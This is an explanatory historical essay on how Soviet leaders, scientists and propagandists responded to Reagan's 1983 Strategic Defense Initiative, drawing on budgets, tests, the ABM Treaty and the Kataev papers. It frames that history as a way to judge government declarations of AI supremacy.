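# The Soviet reaction to the Strategic Defense Initiative, and what it suggests about declared AI supremacy goals

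## The 1983 speech and how to tell a reaction to words from a reaction to deeds

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars, was an American research program on defense against ballistic missiles. It grew out of a televised address by President Ronald Reagan on 23 March 1983 and aimed to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles before they reached American or allied soil. The Soviet Union objected at once. Over the next few years it fought the program at summits and arms talks and approved large weapons programs of its own.

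Historians still disagree about how SDI affected Soviet policy. Pavel Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, describes two camps. One holds that SDI pushed Moscow into concessions by confronting it with a technological race it could not afford. The other holds that the decisive changes came from inside the Soviet Union, and that American policy influenced but did not cause them. Podvig, who works from Soviet documents, sides mostly with the second. Neither camp easily explains a puzzle raised in Physics Today. Soviet scientists quickly pointed out that SDI would be costly, difficult and probably open to circumvention, yet Soviet negotiators kept tying arms control to it.

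The United States announced SDI as a goal before it had the money, organization or working hardware to reach it. Governments now make similar statements about artificial intelligence. A declared AI supremacy goal is a government's public statement that it means to lead or dominate in advanced AI, and rivals have to decide how much of it to believe. Whether the Soviet experience can guide them depends on what exactly Moscow was reacting to.

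### What Reagan announced

Reagan spent most of the speech on the need to rearm against the Soviet threat, not on missile defense. The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004) puts the share at 80 percent of 4,500 words. Reagan wanted Congress to pass his defense budget, and his *Address on Defense* (1983) is full of comparisons meant to show why it should. He told viewers that the Soviet Union had built five new classes of intercontinental missile since 1969, while the United States had introduced none. The Soviet Union also had 1,300 warheads on intermediate-range missiles, he said, and the United States had none. He added that Soviet weapons were now accurate and powerful enough to destroy "virtually all of our missiles on the ground".

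Reagan turned to missile defense at the end of the speech. In the text published as *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), he asked whether free people could base their security on intercepting missiles in flight instead of threatening retaliation. He called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He warned that the task would take "years, probably decades" and might not be finished before the end of the century. He promised to stay within the country's treaty obligations and to keep the nuclear deterrent in the meantime.

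The passage gave no design, budget or date for a working defense. The words "space" and "laser" do not occur in it, although both soon dominated the argument. That night Reagan ordered an effort to *define* a research program. In his *Diary Entry* for the day (1983), he noted that work on the speech had taken about 72 hours and run right up to the deadline. According to *SDI and Arms Control*, the president's vision had been "sprung on an unsuspecting bureaucracy", which then had to turn it into something real.

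For most of 1983, Soviet officials had little to react to beyond a presidential goal. Two days after the speech, Reagan signed a directive (Reagan Library, *March 25, 1983*) that repeated the order to define a program and left guidance on funding to a later study. He commissioned that study on 18 April, in *Study on Eliminating the Threat Posed by Ballistic Missiles* (White House, 1983). He did not order a program to demonstrate the key technologies until January 1984, and the Reagan Library's copy of that directive shows that the demonstrations had to come before anyone could decide on an engineering design. The office that ran SDI opened in March 1984, a year after the speech.

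### Why a defense could look like a threat

By 1983 the two superpowers had lived for years under mutual deterrence, in which neither could attack the other without expecting a devastating reply. In the speech, Reagan defined deterrence as making an adversary conclude that the risks of attacking outweigh any gains. That requires weapons that can survive an attack, so the number of warheads a country owns in peacetime matters less than the number it could still land on the attacker after a first strike.

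Missile defense affects that second number. At the Glassboro summit in June 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained to a bemused Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defenses were destabilizing (National Security Archive, 2021). If one side builds a defense, the other has a reason to build more missiles to overwhelm it, which leads to an arms race. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) describes this link between offense and defense as the shared understanding behind the 1972 ABM Treaty.

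The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their national territory against ballistic missiles. It allowed each country two exceptions, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each site. Under a 1974 protocol, each country kept the right to defend only one site, Moscow for the Soviet Union and a missile field for the United States. Article V also barred both countries from developing, testing or deploying missile defenses based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers on land. Either country could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

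Reagan's promise to respect the treaty was therefore easier to keep at the start of his program than at the end. The treaty does not mention research, so laboratory work could go ahead. But Article I prohibited a defense of the whole country. A Soviet lawyer could see on the night of the speech that the United States would have to renegotiate or abandon the treaty if the program reached its stated goal.

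An example with invented numbers shows why even an imperfect defense mattered. Suppose country B has 5,000 warheads, and country A has missiles accurate enough to destroy 90 percent of them on the ground. After A's first strike, B has 500 left. Without a defense, all 500 reach A, and A's leaders know that an attack would be suicidal. If A has a defense that stops 80 percent of what B launches, 100 get through. That is still a catastrophe, but a smaller one, and in a crisis somebody in A might argue that the country could bear it. If B instead fires all 5,000 warheads first, 1,000 get through, so the defense is of little use against a surprise attack and most useful to a country that has already struck.

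Real defenses make the contrast sharper, because they have a fixed number of interceptors. If A has 400 interceptors that never miss, it stops 8 percent of a full attack of 5,000 and 80 percent of a weakened retaliation of 500.

B can repair its position in more than one way. If the defense always stops 80 percent of incoming warheads, B needs 2,500 surviving warheads to land 500. It could get them by expanding its arsenal to 25,000 warheads, or by protecting its existing 5,000 well enough that half survive. It could also make the defense less effective.

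American intelligence analysts ascribed this reasoning to Soviet planners. In a March 1984 estimate that Podvig quotes, they judged that Moscow would have little confidence in its own missile defenses against a full American attack, but would see considerable value in them against a "degraded" retaliation. Podvig argues that, by the same logic, Moscow could only conclude that Reagan's defense was meant to weaken the Soviet deterrent. This inference from symmetry is strong, since Soviet leaders made that accusation within days of the speech. It also fits with the American missile programs they were watching. The United States was modernizing its strategic missiles in ways that Moscow read as a growing ability to hit Soviet missiles on the ground, and new American missiles able to strike Soviet territory at very short notice were due in Europe at the end of 1983.

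Reagan himself conceded that defenses paired with offensive systems "can be viewed as fostering an aggressive policy", and he added that no one wanted that.

### Words, deeds and arms races

That last assurance is what economists and political scientists call cheap talk, a statement that is easy to make whether or not it is true. So is Reagan's claim that the United States sought "neither military superiority nor political advantage". A president who did want superiority would have said the same, so a Soviet analyst could learn almost nothing from it. A costly action is a step, such as spending, testing, deploying or restricting trade, that a state would be less likely to take if it did not mean what it said. Funding interceptors is better evidence of intent than giving a speech about them, because a government that was bluffing would prefer not to spend the money.

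The announcement of the goal is harder to classify as words or deeds. It committed no money that evening, and any later Congress could refuse to fund the program. But a president who tells a national television audience that he is directing a new program will find it embarrassing to drop, and he controls the departments that draft the budget, so the speech made spending more likely. It probably belongs somewhere between the two categories, closer to words in March 1983 than it was a year later.

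McNamara (1967) gave the classic account of how a rival responds in an arms race in his San Francisco speech, *Mutual Deterrence*. He argued that if the United States deployed a heavy missile defense across the country, the Soviets would have a strong motive to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it (summarized in U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). He called this the action-reaction phenomenon. His wording, which Arms Control Wonk (2014) reprints, is broader than the usual summary. He held that actions, or "even realistically potential actions", on one side necessarily trigger reactions on the other.

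An announced program is a potential action. In McNamara's view, a state need not wait for hardware before reacting, because weapons take so long to develop that waiting could leave it years behind. So a reaction to a speech can be rational if the people reacting think the program is realistic. Much of the Soviet reaction depended on whether SDI seemed realistic, and that judgment changed as engineers examined the technology and American funding began.

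McNamara's speech is also a problem for his theory. He used it to announce that the United States would deploy a missile defense, after a long discussion of the arms race and the limited usefulness of nuclear weapons. Halperin (2011), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, calls this the most puzzling event in the affair and looks for the explanation in bureaucratic and domestic politics. Armed services want weapons, contractors want orders and presidents want to protect themselves from critics. These motives exist without a foreign threat, although a threat makes the requests easier to grant. A Soviet program could have similar causes.

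The United States was also reacting to the Soviet Union. The January 1984 directive justified SDI partly by "growing concern" that the Soviet Union might break out of the ABM Treaty with defenses of its own. Hoffman points out in *Mutually Assured Misperception on SDI* that censors had removed that passage from the versions released earlier. Each government could describe its own program as a response to the other's provocation.

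### Who decided in Moscow

The Soviet reaction came from several organizations with different jobs and interests. The Politburo, the small committee that ran the Communist Party and through it the state, set negotiating positions and could stop or allow a politically sensitive test. The party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers (the formal government) jointly authorized major weapons programs. The General Staff planned for war and took a leading part in arms-control policy.

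Below them was the defense industry, a group of ministries that owned the design bureaus and factories. The Military Industrial Commission (VPK in Russian) coordinated weapons development among them. The two most relevant ministries here were the Ministry of General Machine Building, which despite its name was responsible for missiles and spacecraft, and the Ministry of Radio Industry, which handled missile defense, early warning and command systems. Both had anti-satellite projects, so an American program in space gave each of them a reason to ask for more work.

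Podvig finds that political and military leaders worried that new missile defenses would be destabilizing, but that these worries had essentially no effect on what the industry proposed, because it did not normally consider them when making decisions. The leadership also lacked confidence that it could control the industry. We might therefore learn a good deal about a ministry's ambitions from a Soviet laser project, but little about what the Politburo feared.

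Arms-control questions went through a separate interagency working group called the "Five", which brought together the Defense Ministry, the Foreign Ministry, the KGB, the VPK and the Central Committee's departments. According to the *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko, 2007), 30 to 40 people attended its meetings.

### Four questions for each Soviet measure

Because so many people were involved, the timing of a Soviet measure after March 1983 is weak evidence of its cause. Four questions help to narrow down the cause.

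1. *Did the measure begin before the speech?* If so, the speech did not cause it, though it may have enlarged or accelerated it. This disposes of a good deal. Podvig found very few new projects in the Soviet packages that officials later presented as answers to SDI.
2. *What event came just before it?* The speech competes with American weapon tests, the missile deployments in Europe, the founding of the SDI office in 1984 and the schedules of Soviet engineers. An order signed days after an American test points to the test. Timing can mislead, though, since a proposal could spend months travelling between a ministry and the government.
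3. *Who asked for it, and who gained by it?* When the ministry that would receive the contract makes the proposal, fear of the United States is not needed to explain it. A measure that cost its sponsor something is better evidence of real alarm.
4. *Did it change money and hardware, or only words?* A draft treaty and a flight test are both reactions, but a government can produce the first in a few weeks with a handful of diplomats.

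Estimates of what Soviet weapons programs cost are the weakest part of the evidence. Podvig considers them very unreliable because nobody knows how comparable the figures are across programs or years, so he relies on flight tests and deployed hardware instead. Lists of programs can also be misleading, because Soviet officials seldom cancelled a project formally. They let it run out of funds and political support, so a program could still exist officially after work on it had stopped.

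The answers will not always agree. A laser project that began in the 1970s and received fresh support in 1984 was an old plan, but the timing of the new support suggests it may have been a reaction. Dates also can't show what Moscow would have done if Reagan had spoken only about the defense budget.

### The Kataev papers

Until researchers gained access to Soviet documents, they depended largely on participants' recollections, which were contradictory. Former officials usually insisted that they had seen SDI's limits very early and had never changed policy because of it, but they also admitted that it had seriously worried the leadership.

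The most useful documents come from Vitalii Kataev, a missile engineer. He spent fourteen years at the Southern Factory, a major missile plant in Dnepropetrovsk, before joining the Central Committee's defense-industry department in 1974. He helped organize the "Five" and worked on arms negotiations into the Gorbachev years. He kept copies of official papers and took notes at meetings. The Hoover Institution in California acquired the collection in 2002, the year after his death, and Podvig credits David Hoffman with discovering it there. Its 20 boxes contain Central Committee resolutions, instructions to negotiators, technical tables and diaries.

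Kataev's papers are records made at the time for use inside the government, so they are better evidence than memoirs written after the Soviet collapse. They are still one official's papers, and what he kept reflects his position. He saw the defense industry firsthand but had less direct knowledge of what Politburo members said to one another in private, or what the KGB told them about American intentions.

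Coverage is uneven over time too. Porfirenko's register dates the files of correspondence and reports around Mikhail Gorbachev, and those on nuclear and space talks, to 1986–1991. The diaries it lists for 1982 to 1984 are mostly working notes on design bureaus, defense factories and new technology. The collection is therefore a good guide to how the industry shaped its programs and how the leadership handled SDI after 1985, but it is thinner for the months just after the speech. The absence of a fear or an argument from Kataev's notes for 1983 is only weak evidence that nobody in Moscow voiced it.

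## What the United States funded, tested and could build

Soviet officials could follow most of the American program from public sources. Congress fought over the SDI budget every year, newspapers reported the cuts, and the defense laws for fiscal 1985 required the Department of Defense to report its SDI plans to Congress. But Reagan set up the program in a secret directive on 6 January 1984, the White House's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984). It put the Defense Department in charge, with a program manager who would report directly to the secretary, and gave priority to weapons that could destroy missiles without a nuclear explosion. Reagan also wanted to be able to deploy a limited defense early if the Soviet Union deployed one first.

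Reagan told officials to keep their public statements about SDI "low key". He tried again in May 1985 with a White House directive, *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), which describes SDI as research to find out whether and how advanced defenses could help. But he did not always follow this guidance himself. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, quotes a complaint by Kenneth Adelman, the head of the American arms-control agency, that Reagan "vastly exaggerated SDI's promise" by claiming a system could be ready to deploy within a few years. Soviet analysts therefore heard both the official description of SDI as research and a more alarming one from the president.

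### What Congress paid for

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger formally chartered SDI's new office, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), in April 1984. According to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a history of the program by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), SDIO took over most of the Army's advanced missile-defense work, much of the Pentagon's existing research on lasers and particle beams, and parts of an Air Force program for watching objects in space. Some of that research went back to the late 1950s. GAO warns against comparing SDI's budget directly with earlier spending on missile defense, because part of the apparent increase came from moving existing projects into SDI.

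SDI's first budget was for fiscal 1985, which began in October 1984, eighteen months after the speech. Reagan asked for $1.8 billion and Congress voted $1.4 billion, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*. For fiscal 1987, Congress voted $3.2 billion, more than double the first budget but a third less than Reagan wanted. He asked for $5.2 billion for fiscal 1988, almost as much as the Army's request for all its research and development.

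Congress cut the SDI budget request every year. GAO puts the average shortfall between 1985 and 1993 at 29 percent. The Missile Defense Agency's figures give about 25 percent, probably because the two sources sometimes use different request figures for the same year. For fiscal 1990, for example, the agency lists a request of $4.6 billion, which was Reagan's last proposal after President George H. W. Bush cut it by $1 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Congress's SDI Cuts Deserve a Bush Veto*.

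The shortfall was larger when measured against the original plan. In the summer of 1983, Yonas led the directed-energy panel of the study Reagan commissioned after the speech. By his account, the study proposed $25 billion of research over five years, after which a president could decide whether to deploy anything. Congress approved $14.7 billion for those five years.

In September 1986, a few weeks before Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik, a Senate committee approved $3.4 billion of the $4.8 billion Reagan had requested for SDI. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Committee Cuts ‘Star Wars’ Funding* reported that several senators and lobbyists expected budgets to stay at that level, which would give the program $15 billion over five years instead of the $33 billion Reagan was seeking. Administration officials had said they needed full funding just to determine whether SDI was feasible. In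 November the Republicans lost the Senate. The State Department's *Preface* to its documents on SDI describes contentious debates in 1987 over how to preserve the program's funding, when a deficit law was also forcing automatic defense cuts.

A careful Soviet reader could see that the Americans were spending billions of dollars a year on research, but that Congress was not funding the program Reagan described.

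### What a laser in space would have to do

The case for putting weapons in space rests on the boost phase, the first few minutes of a missile's flight, while its engines burn and before it releases its warheads. The bright flame makes a rising missile easy to detect, and one hit can destroy as many as ten warheads. But Soviet missiles would be thousands of kilometers from American territory during this phase, and a defense would have only about three to five minutes to reach them. The short time favors lasers, whose beams cross 3,000 kilometers in a hundredth of a second.

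The difficulty is delivering enough heat. A laser disables a missile by heating its skin until the skin fails, and every beam spreads as it travels. With perfect optics, the time that the beam must stay on one spot is roughly

t = 4Hλ²R² / (πPD²)

where H is the energy needed to burn through a given area of skin, λ is the laser's wavelength, R is the distance to the missile, P is the laser's power and D is the diameter of the mirror that focuses the beam. Doubling the power halves the time. Doubling the mirror's diameter cuts the time to a quarter, and doubling the distance multiplies it by four.

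Suppose a 20-megawatt orbiting laser has a 10-meter mirror, about four times as wide as the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror. It burns hydrogen and fluorine to produce infrared light with a wavelength of about 2.7 micrometers. If it must deliver 10 kilojoules per square centimeter to destroy a missile 3,000 kilometers away, it needs about 4 seconds. It could destroy about 40 missiles in a three-minute boost phase if it lost no time turning between them and kept its beam on a spot less than a meter wide on each accelerating rocket.

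Stopping a launch of 1,000 missiles would take about 25 of these lasers within range at once. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so most of the fleet would be over other parts of the Earth, and the United States would need several times that number.

A 200-kilowatt laser, which was close to the state of the art in the mid-1980s, would need about 7 minutes per missile, longer than the boost phase. In 1987 the American Physical Society published a study of directed-energy weapons, which damage a target with a beam. Its panel included leading laser scientists, one of them a Nobel laureate. They reported that hydrogen-fluoride lasers had exceeded 200 kilowatts with an acceptable beam and needed at least 100 times more power. Excimer lasers, which produce short pulses of ultraviolet light, needed at least 10,000 times more energy in each pulse. The panel expected that it would take another decade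 or more of research just to make an informed decision on whether these weapons could work.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, was skeptical early on. In an April 1984 background paper for the office, the physicist Ashton Carter judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defense too remote to guide public expectations or national policy. In 1988 the office examined the software a defense would need and saw a significant chance of catastrophic failure in the first real battle, because nobody could rehearse a nuclear war under realistic conditions. Both reports were public, and Soviet scientists led by Evgeny Velikhov had their own doubts.

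The most disputed idea was the X-ray laser, which would be powered by a nuclear explosion. The physicist Edward Teller promoted it as the key to an effective defense. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, later called it "a pack of lies", according to Yonas. Yonas believes that by 1986 SDI had few if any technical achievements that could have prompted a giant arms race. He wrote this decades later, with hindsight, but he had helped plan the program and had no obvious reason to belittle it.

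Sensors and interceptors also received more money than directed energy. Of the $30.4 billion that GAO counts up to 1993, $7.9 billion went to sensors, $7.4 billion to interceptors that destroy a target by hitting it, and $5.2 billion to directed energy. Nearly half of Congress's cut to the fiscal 1987 request came from directed energy. SDIO later canceled Starlab, an experiment in aiming laser weapons, after spending $600 million on it. In a separate report on the beam weapons, also titled *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), GAO found that the orbiting chemical laser had received $873 million of the $1,121 million planned in 1984. SDIO estimated that research on the laser needed two more years.

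### The Homing Overlay test and the plan to deceive Moscow

SDI's best evidence that something worked came from an older Army project, the Homing Overlay Experiment. It tested an interceptor that found a warhead with an infrared sensor and destroyed it by collision. Earlier American interceptors carried nuclear warheads because they could not hit a target directly, according to The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an Army history. The first test flight, in February 1983, a month before Reagan's speech, missed its target, and so did the next two. In June 1984 the fourth interceptor hit its target over the Pacific, the first success of its kind.

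Nine years later, former Reagan officials told a newspaper that the government had run a deception program around these tests. They said that Weinberger had approved it, which he would neither confirm nor deny. Scientists from the project said that their colleagues had rigged the fourth test so that Congress would keep paying. The Los Angeles Times summarized these allegations in *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*.

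Congress asked GAO to investigate, and GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) supports only part of the story. The Defense Department did have a plan to make near misses look like hits, to influence Soviet views of American missile defense. The plan covered the first two flights but affected neither result, and the department dropped it before the third. Some of the deception equipment stayed on the target afterward, but the test data showed that the fourth interceptor had hit its target and that the collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed it. GAO also found that the interceptor had steered by its own sensor, not a beacon on the target.

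The 1984 test was easier than it looked, however, because the project team had made the target more visible in infrared. GAO considered this reasonable because nobody was sure how well the sensor would perform. The Defense Department did not tell Congress about this change or the deception plan. A Soviet analyst could correctly have concluded from the hit that the Americans could strike one warhead with one rocket, but not that they could do the same against thousands of warheads mixed with decoys.

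The deception plan can't explain much of the Soviet reaction, since it produced no fake success for Moscow to see. It also began before SDI existed. Some people have described all of SDI as a trick. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, reportedly called it "the greatest sting operation in history". Yonas says there was no sting and no plan, although he suspects that other American disinformation may have contributed to the exaggerated claims that reached Gorbachev.

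### Deployment dates without the money

For its first three years SDI was officially research, meant to let a president decide in the early 1990s whether to develop a defense. In December 1986 Reagan approved the outline of a deployment in stages, and by June 1987 SDIO had put dates on it. CIA's *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987) gives the schedule:

- **1992–95:** interceptors on the ground and in space, with the sensors to guide them, would attack missiles during boost and warheads as they coasted through space.
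- **1996–98:** more interceptors, and satellites better able to tell warheads from decoys.
- **From 1999:** lasers or other directed-energy weapons in space.

The beam weapons that had alarmed many people came last. GAO lists the aims of the first phase as denying the Soviet Union the objectives of an initial strike, blunting later strikes and complicating Soviet planning. These aims fell far short of making nuclear weapons obsolete, but Soviet planners had reason to fear a partial defense of this kind.

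In September 1987 Weinberger moved the first phase into "demonstration and validation", the stage of Pentagon purchasing before full engineering development. The first phase was estimated to cost $145.7 billion, which would have taken about 40 years to pay for at the $3.6 billion that Congress voted for the following year. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, pointed out that the design was still at an early stage and had significant technical problems. By November 1989 SDIO had lowered its estimate to $55.3 billion, partly by redesigning the system and buying fewer weapons, and partly by changing how it estimated costs.

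SDIO first wanted to house its orbiting interceptors in large satellites known as garages, with several in each. These satellites were expensive and made tempting targets, since one shot could disable several interceptors. In one of the main redesigns, "Brilliant Pebbles" replaced the garages in April 1990. These were to be thousands of small rockets orbiting separately, each with its own sensors and enough computing power to find and attack a missile by itself.

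Putting the interceptor fleet into space required launch capacity orders of magnitude larger and cheaper than anything available, according to *Weapons in Space*, Pennington's (2025) review of a book by the historian Aaron Bateman. The space shuttle never became cheap, and the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986 effectively ruled out that way of launching the interceptors.

Brilliant Pebbles cost $1.2 billion and, as Savranskaya notes in *Review Essay 124* (2025), never worked in tests. Its original purpose was also disappearing. In January 1991 Bush redirected SDI toward accidental launches and small attacks, and that December Congress excluded space-based interceptors from the first planned deployment. In May 1993, after ten years in which SDI had put no working missile defense in orbit, Defense Secretary Les Aspin declared "the end of the Star Wars era." He renamed SDIO and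 made defense against shorter-range missiles its first priority.

### Bateman's case for taking the program seriously

SDI produced little hardware, but Bateman argues that it should be seen as part of a wider American military effort in space that began before Reagan took office. His book *Weapons in Space* (2024) draws on newly declassified records. According to The Space Review's article of the same name, President Gerald Ford concluded in the mid-1970s that space could no longer be a sanctuary from weapons, and he authorized an American anti-satellite weapon. Jimmy Carter continued the work while trying and failing to negotiate a ban.

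SDI technology overlapped with the anti-satellite effort because satellites are much easier to target than a missile attack. A satellite follows a predictable orbit and the attacker can choose when to strike, while a missile defense has to deal with hundreds or thousands of objects within half an hour, at a time the enemy chooses. An interceptor that couldn't stop a missile attack could therefore still threaten the satellites that Soviet forces relied on. According to Pennington's summary of Bateman, the Soviets understood this. SDI's managers also wanted anti-satellite weapons of their own to protect their equipment in orbit from Soviet attack.

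Bateman, whom Savranskaya quotes, concludes that Reagan sincerely promised not to use SDI offensively but that Gorbachev was still right about its offensive potential. Savranskaya, who studies Soviet documents at the National Security Archive, goes further, calling SDI "at its core, a plan for space superiority". That is probably too strong. The Space Review describes a program that had contradictory aims, that Reagan and a few advisers imposed from the top, and whose technology Reagan at times offered to share with Moscow. SDI's overlap with anti-satellite weapons gave the Soviets reason for concern whether or not anyone in Washington planned for superiority.

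Savranskaya also criticizes Bateman for not evaluating the intelligence that American leaders relied on. She argues that fear of Soviet advances in space helped drive the American programs, but that most American estimates of the early 1980s exaggerated Soviet strategic capabilities. Even so, these fears could lead to working weapons. In September 1985, under a program separate from SDI, the Air Force destroyed an American satellite with a missile launched from a fighter aircraft.

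### Words, money and hardware by year

Each row of the table gives a calendar year and the budget that Congress considered for the fiscal year starting that October. The amounts are Missile Defense Agency figures, in billions of dollars.

| Year | Statements and decisions | Requested / voted | Tests and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Reagan announces the goal in March | No separate SDI budget | Homing Overlay interceptors miss in three flights |
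| 1984 | Reagan orders technology demonstrations in January; SDIO starts work in March | 1.8 / 1.4 | A Homing Overlay interceptor hits its target in June |
| 1985 | Reagan tells officials in May to present SDI as research | 3.7 / 2.8 | The Air Force destroys a satellite in September, outside SDI |
| 1986 | Reagan refuses in October to confine SDI to the laboratory and approves a phased deployment outline in December | 4.8 / 3.2 | The loss of Challenger grounds the shuttle fleet |
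| 1987 | SDIO sets deployment dates by June; Weinberger advances the first phase in September | 5.2 / 3.6 | Physicists publish their finding that beam weapons need at least 100 times better performance |
| 1988 | The Defense Science Board suggests starting with 100 interceptors | 4.5 / 3.7 | The first phase is still a changing design |
| 1989 | Bush orders a review of SDI | 4.6 / 4.0 | Experts review whether Brilliant Pebbles is feasible |
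| 1990 | SDIO adopts Brilliant Pebbles in April | 4.5 / 2.9 | The orbiting garages drop out of the design |
| 1991 | Bush limits the goal to small attacks in January | 5.2 / 4.1 | SDIO cuts back its laser demonstrations |
| 1992 | Congress delays the date for a first ground site | 5.4 / 3.8 | Congress still bars space weapons from the first deployment |
| 1993 | Aspin ends the program under its old name in May | 3.8 / 2.8 | Brilliant Pebbles returns to basic technology work |

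## Andropov's public reply and the 1983 space-weapons proposals

Yuri Andropov answered Reagan within four days, when the United States had no budget, office or design for missile defense. He had led the Soviet Union since November 1982, after fifteen years as head of the KGB. He replied in an interview that the state news agency TASS released on 26 March 1983 and the party newspaper Pravda published the next day. According to Time's *Reagan for the Defense*, it was only the second time since he took power that he had personally responded to an American initiative in this way.

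Much of the interview was about other weapons. Andropov accused Reagan of a "deliberate lie" about Soviet missiles in Europe. In March 1982 the Soviet Union had announced a freeze on deploying medium-range missiles there, but Western governments said it was still deploying them. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, the American ambassador, Hartman (1983), wrote that the tone was the sharpest from a top Soviet leader for some time. He attributed it partly to the missile-defense speech and partly to lingering irritation over an earlier speech in Orlando, in which Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". He also noticed that Andropov was more careful than TASS, which had at first alleged a violation of the ABM Treaty, a charge Andropov did not repeat.

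*Excerpts From Soviet Statements on BMD* (BMD is ballistic missile defense) gives Andropov's argument against the defense itself at length. He granted that the idea might appeal to laymen. But the United States, he said, would go on improving its offensive missiles "at full tilt" until it could strike first. If it could also shoot down the Soviet missiles that survived, the Soviet Union could not retaliate. He therefore called a defense added to growing offensive forces "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union". He also said that only restraint on defenses had made limits on offensive weapons possible, and warned that both kinds of weapon would multiply if Washington abandoned that restraint.

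Andropov's argument depends on the American offensive buildup, and Reagan had supplied the evidence by spending most of his speech asking for more weapons. If Reagan had offered to give up accurate land-based missiles as the defense grew, Andropov would have had a much weaker case. Andropov's claim about American motives went further than his evidence, since a government that only wanted to survive an attack might have bought the same weapons. Lambeth and Lewis (1988) point out in *The Strategic Defense Initiative in Soviet Planning and Policy* that American officials had long made almost the same accusation about Soviet missiles and defenses.

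In April, Andropov repeated the charge to the West German magazine Der Spiegel, saying that American leaders who believed themselves safe from retaliation might be tempted to reach for the firing button. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 April 1983 from the Permanent Representative* (1983), the Soviet ambassador asked the secretary-general to circulate the interview to member states.

### A slow start to the propaganda campaign

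*Soviet Views on SDI* (FitzGerald 1987) describes a campaign that began promptly with Andropov's interview and kept nearly the same themes afterward. Lambeth and Lewis, writing for the U.S. Air Force, agree about the themes but not the pace. They think that taking four days to reply was slow by Kremlin standards and suggests the Soviets were surprised, and they date the full campaign to mid-1984.

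Lambeth and Lewis give two persuasive examples from 1983 of senior Soviet officials saying little or nothing about missile defense. In June Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then deputy chief of the General Staff, published an article contrasting American and Soviet military policy without mentioning it. In July Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov mentioned it once, in passing, in an interview about American missiles. They argue that Moscow was busy trying to stop NATO from deploying new missiles in Western Europe and did not want to distract the protesters there.

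By mid-1984 that effort had failed and the missiles were arriving. SDI by then had an office, a five-year plan for $26 billion and a successful interception over the Pacific, and the Air Force had launched an anti-satellite missile from a fighter. That June, a Moscow radio commentator said most observers had at first taken Reagan's idea for something out of a Hollywood film, but that it was no longer a matter for irony. The sustained campaign therefore looks more like a response to American spending and tests than to the speech. It is hard to say how much of the campaign they explain, because Soviet propagandists lost their main cause in Europe at about the same time as SDI took shape.

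Soviet spokesmen adapted their message to each audience. They told West Europeans that a shield over the United States would leave Europe exposed. One warned that Europeans would suffer while Americans survived Armageddon thousands of miles away. For American audiences, they quoted American critics of SDI and tried to dispel the impression that a missile defense must be defensive in purpose. Georgii Arbatov, the leading Soviet specialist on the United States, complained in December 1984 that a great majority of Americans had fallen for this idea. Members of Congress, if persuaded, could refuse to fund SDI or the anti-satellite tests. Lambeth and Lewis believe that Moscow hoped to defeat SDI politically before having to pay for weapons to counter it.

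The Soviet arguments did not fit together well. Speakers said that the defense could not work, that it would damage the American economy, that the Soviet Union could defeat it cheaply and that it would bring nuclear war closer. Some of these claims are consistent, because a defense that works poorly could still be dangerous. Roald Sagdeyev, the director of the Soviet Institute of Space Research, told an American magazine in April 1984 that the system would always leak and that an attacker could foil it at lower cost. He added that leaders who knew it leaked might be tempted to strike first, so that fewer missiles came back at them.

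The economic argument was more awkward, because if SDI was going to ruin the United States, the Soviet Union had little reason to object. In 1985, West German interviewers put a version of this point to Alexei Arbatov, an arms-control specialist and Georgii's son. He replied that Moscow was worried about American workers, who would be the first to suffer.

FitzGerald found that Soviet speakers also hardly ever mentioned their own country's military activity in space, and when they did, it was mostly to deny it. She still treats several of the recurring themes as real beliefs, because they also appeared in publications meant for Soviet readers, including military officers whom the leadership had no reason to mislead. Lambeth and Lewis see real fears too, but warn against treating every Soviet statement as evidence of fear. FitzGerald also notes that Soviet writers were already complaining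 about the American "militarization of space" in the late 1960s, so the same complaint in 1983 is weak evidence of how they saw SDI.

### The August offer to ban space weapons

On 18 August 1983 Andropov met eight American senators in the Kremlin and made two proposals, which Pell, Long and colleagues (1983) reported to the Senate in *Dangerous Stalemate*. Under the first, a unilateral moratorium, the Soviet Union would not put anti-satellite weapons into space as long as other countries, including the United States, did not either. The second was a treaty that would ban weapons in space that could hit targets on the ground, in the air or in orbit, and would require both countries to scrap their existing anti-satellite weapons and build no new ones. Soviet diplomats submitted a draft of the treaty to the United Nations a few days later.

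Both proposals could have hampered Reagan's plan, and some Western experts told reporters at the time that Reagan had prompted them. Podvig disagrees, and regards the draft and the moratorium as extensions of earlier Soviet efforts to ban space weapons and as a reaction to a campaign by scientists in several countries against anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union had submitted a draft treaty on space weapons to the United Nations in 1981, two years before Reagan's speech. Before Reagan spoke, American scientists had also drafted a letter appealing for a ban, and Andropov answered them in April.

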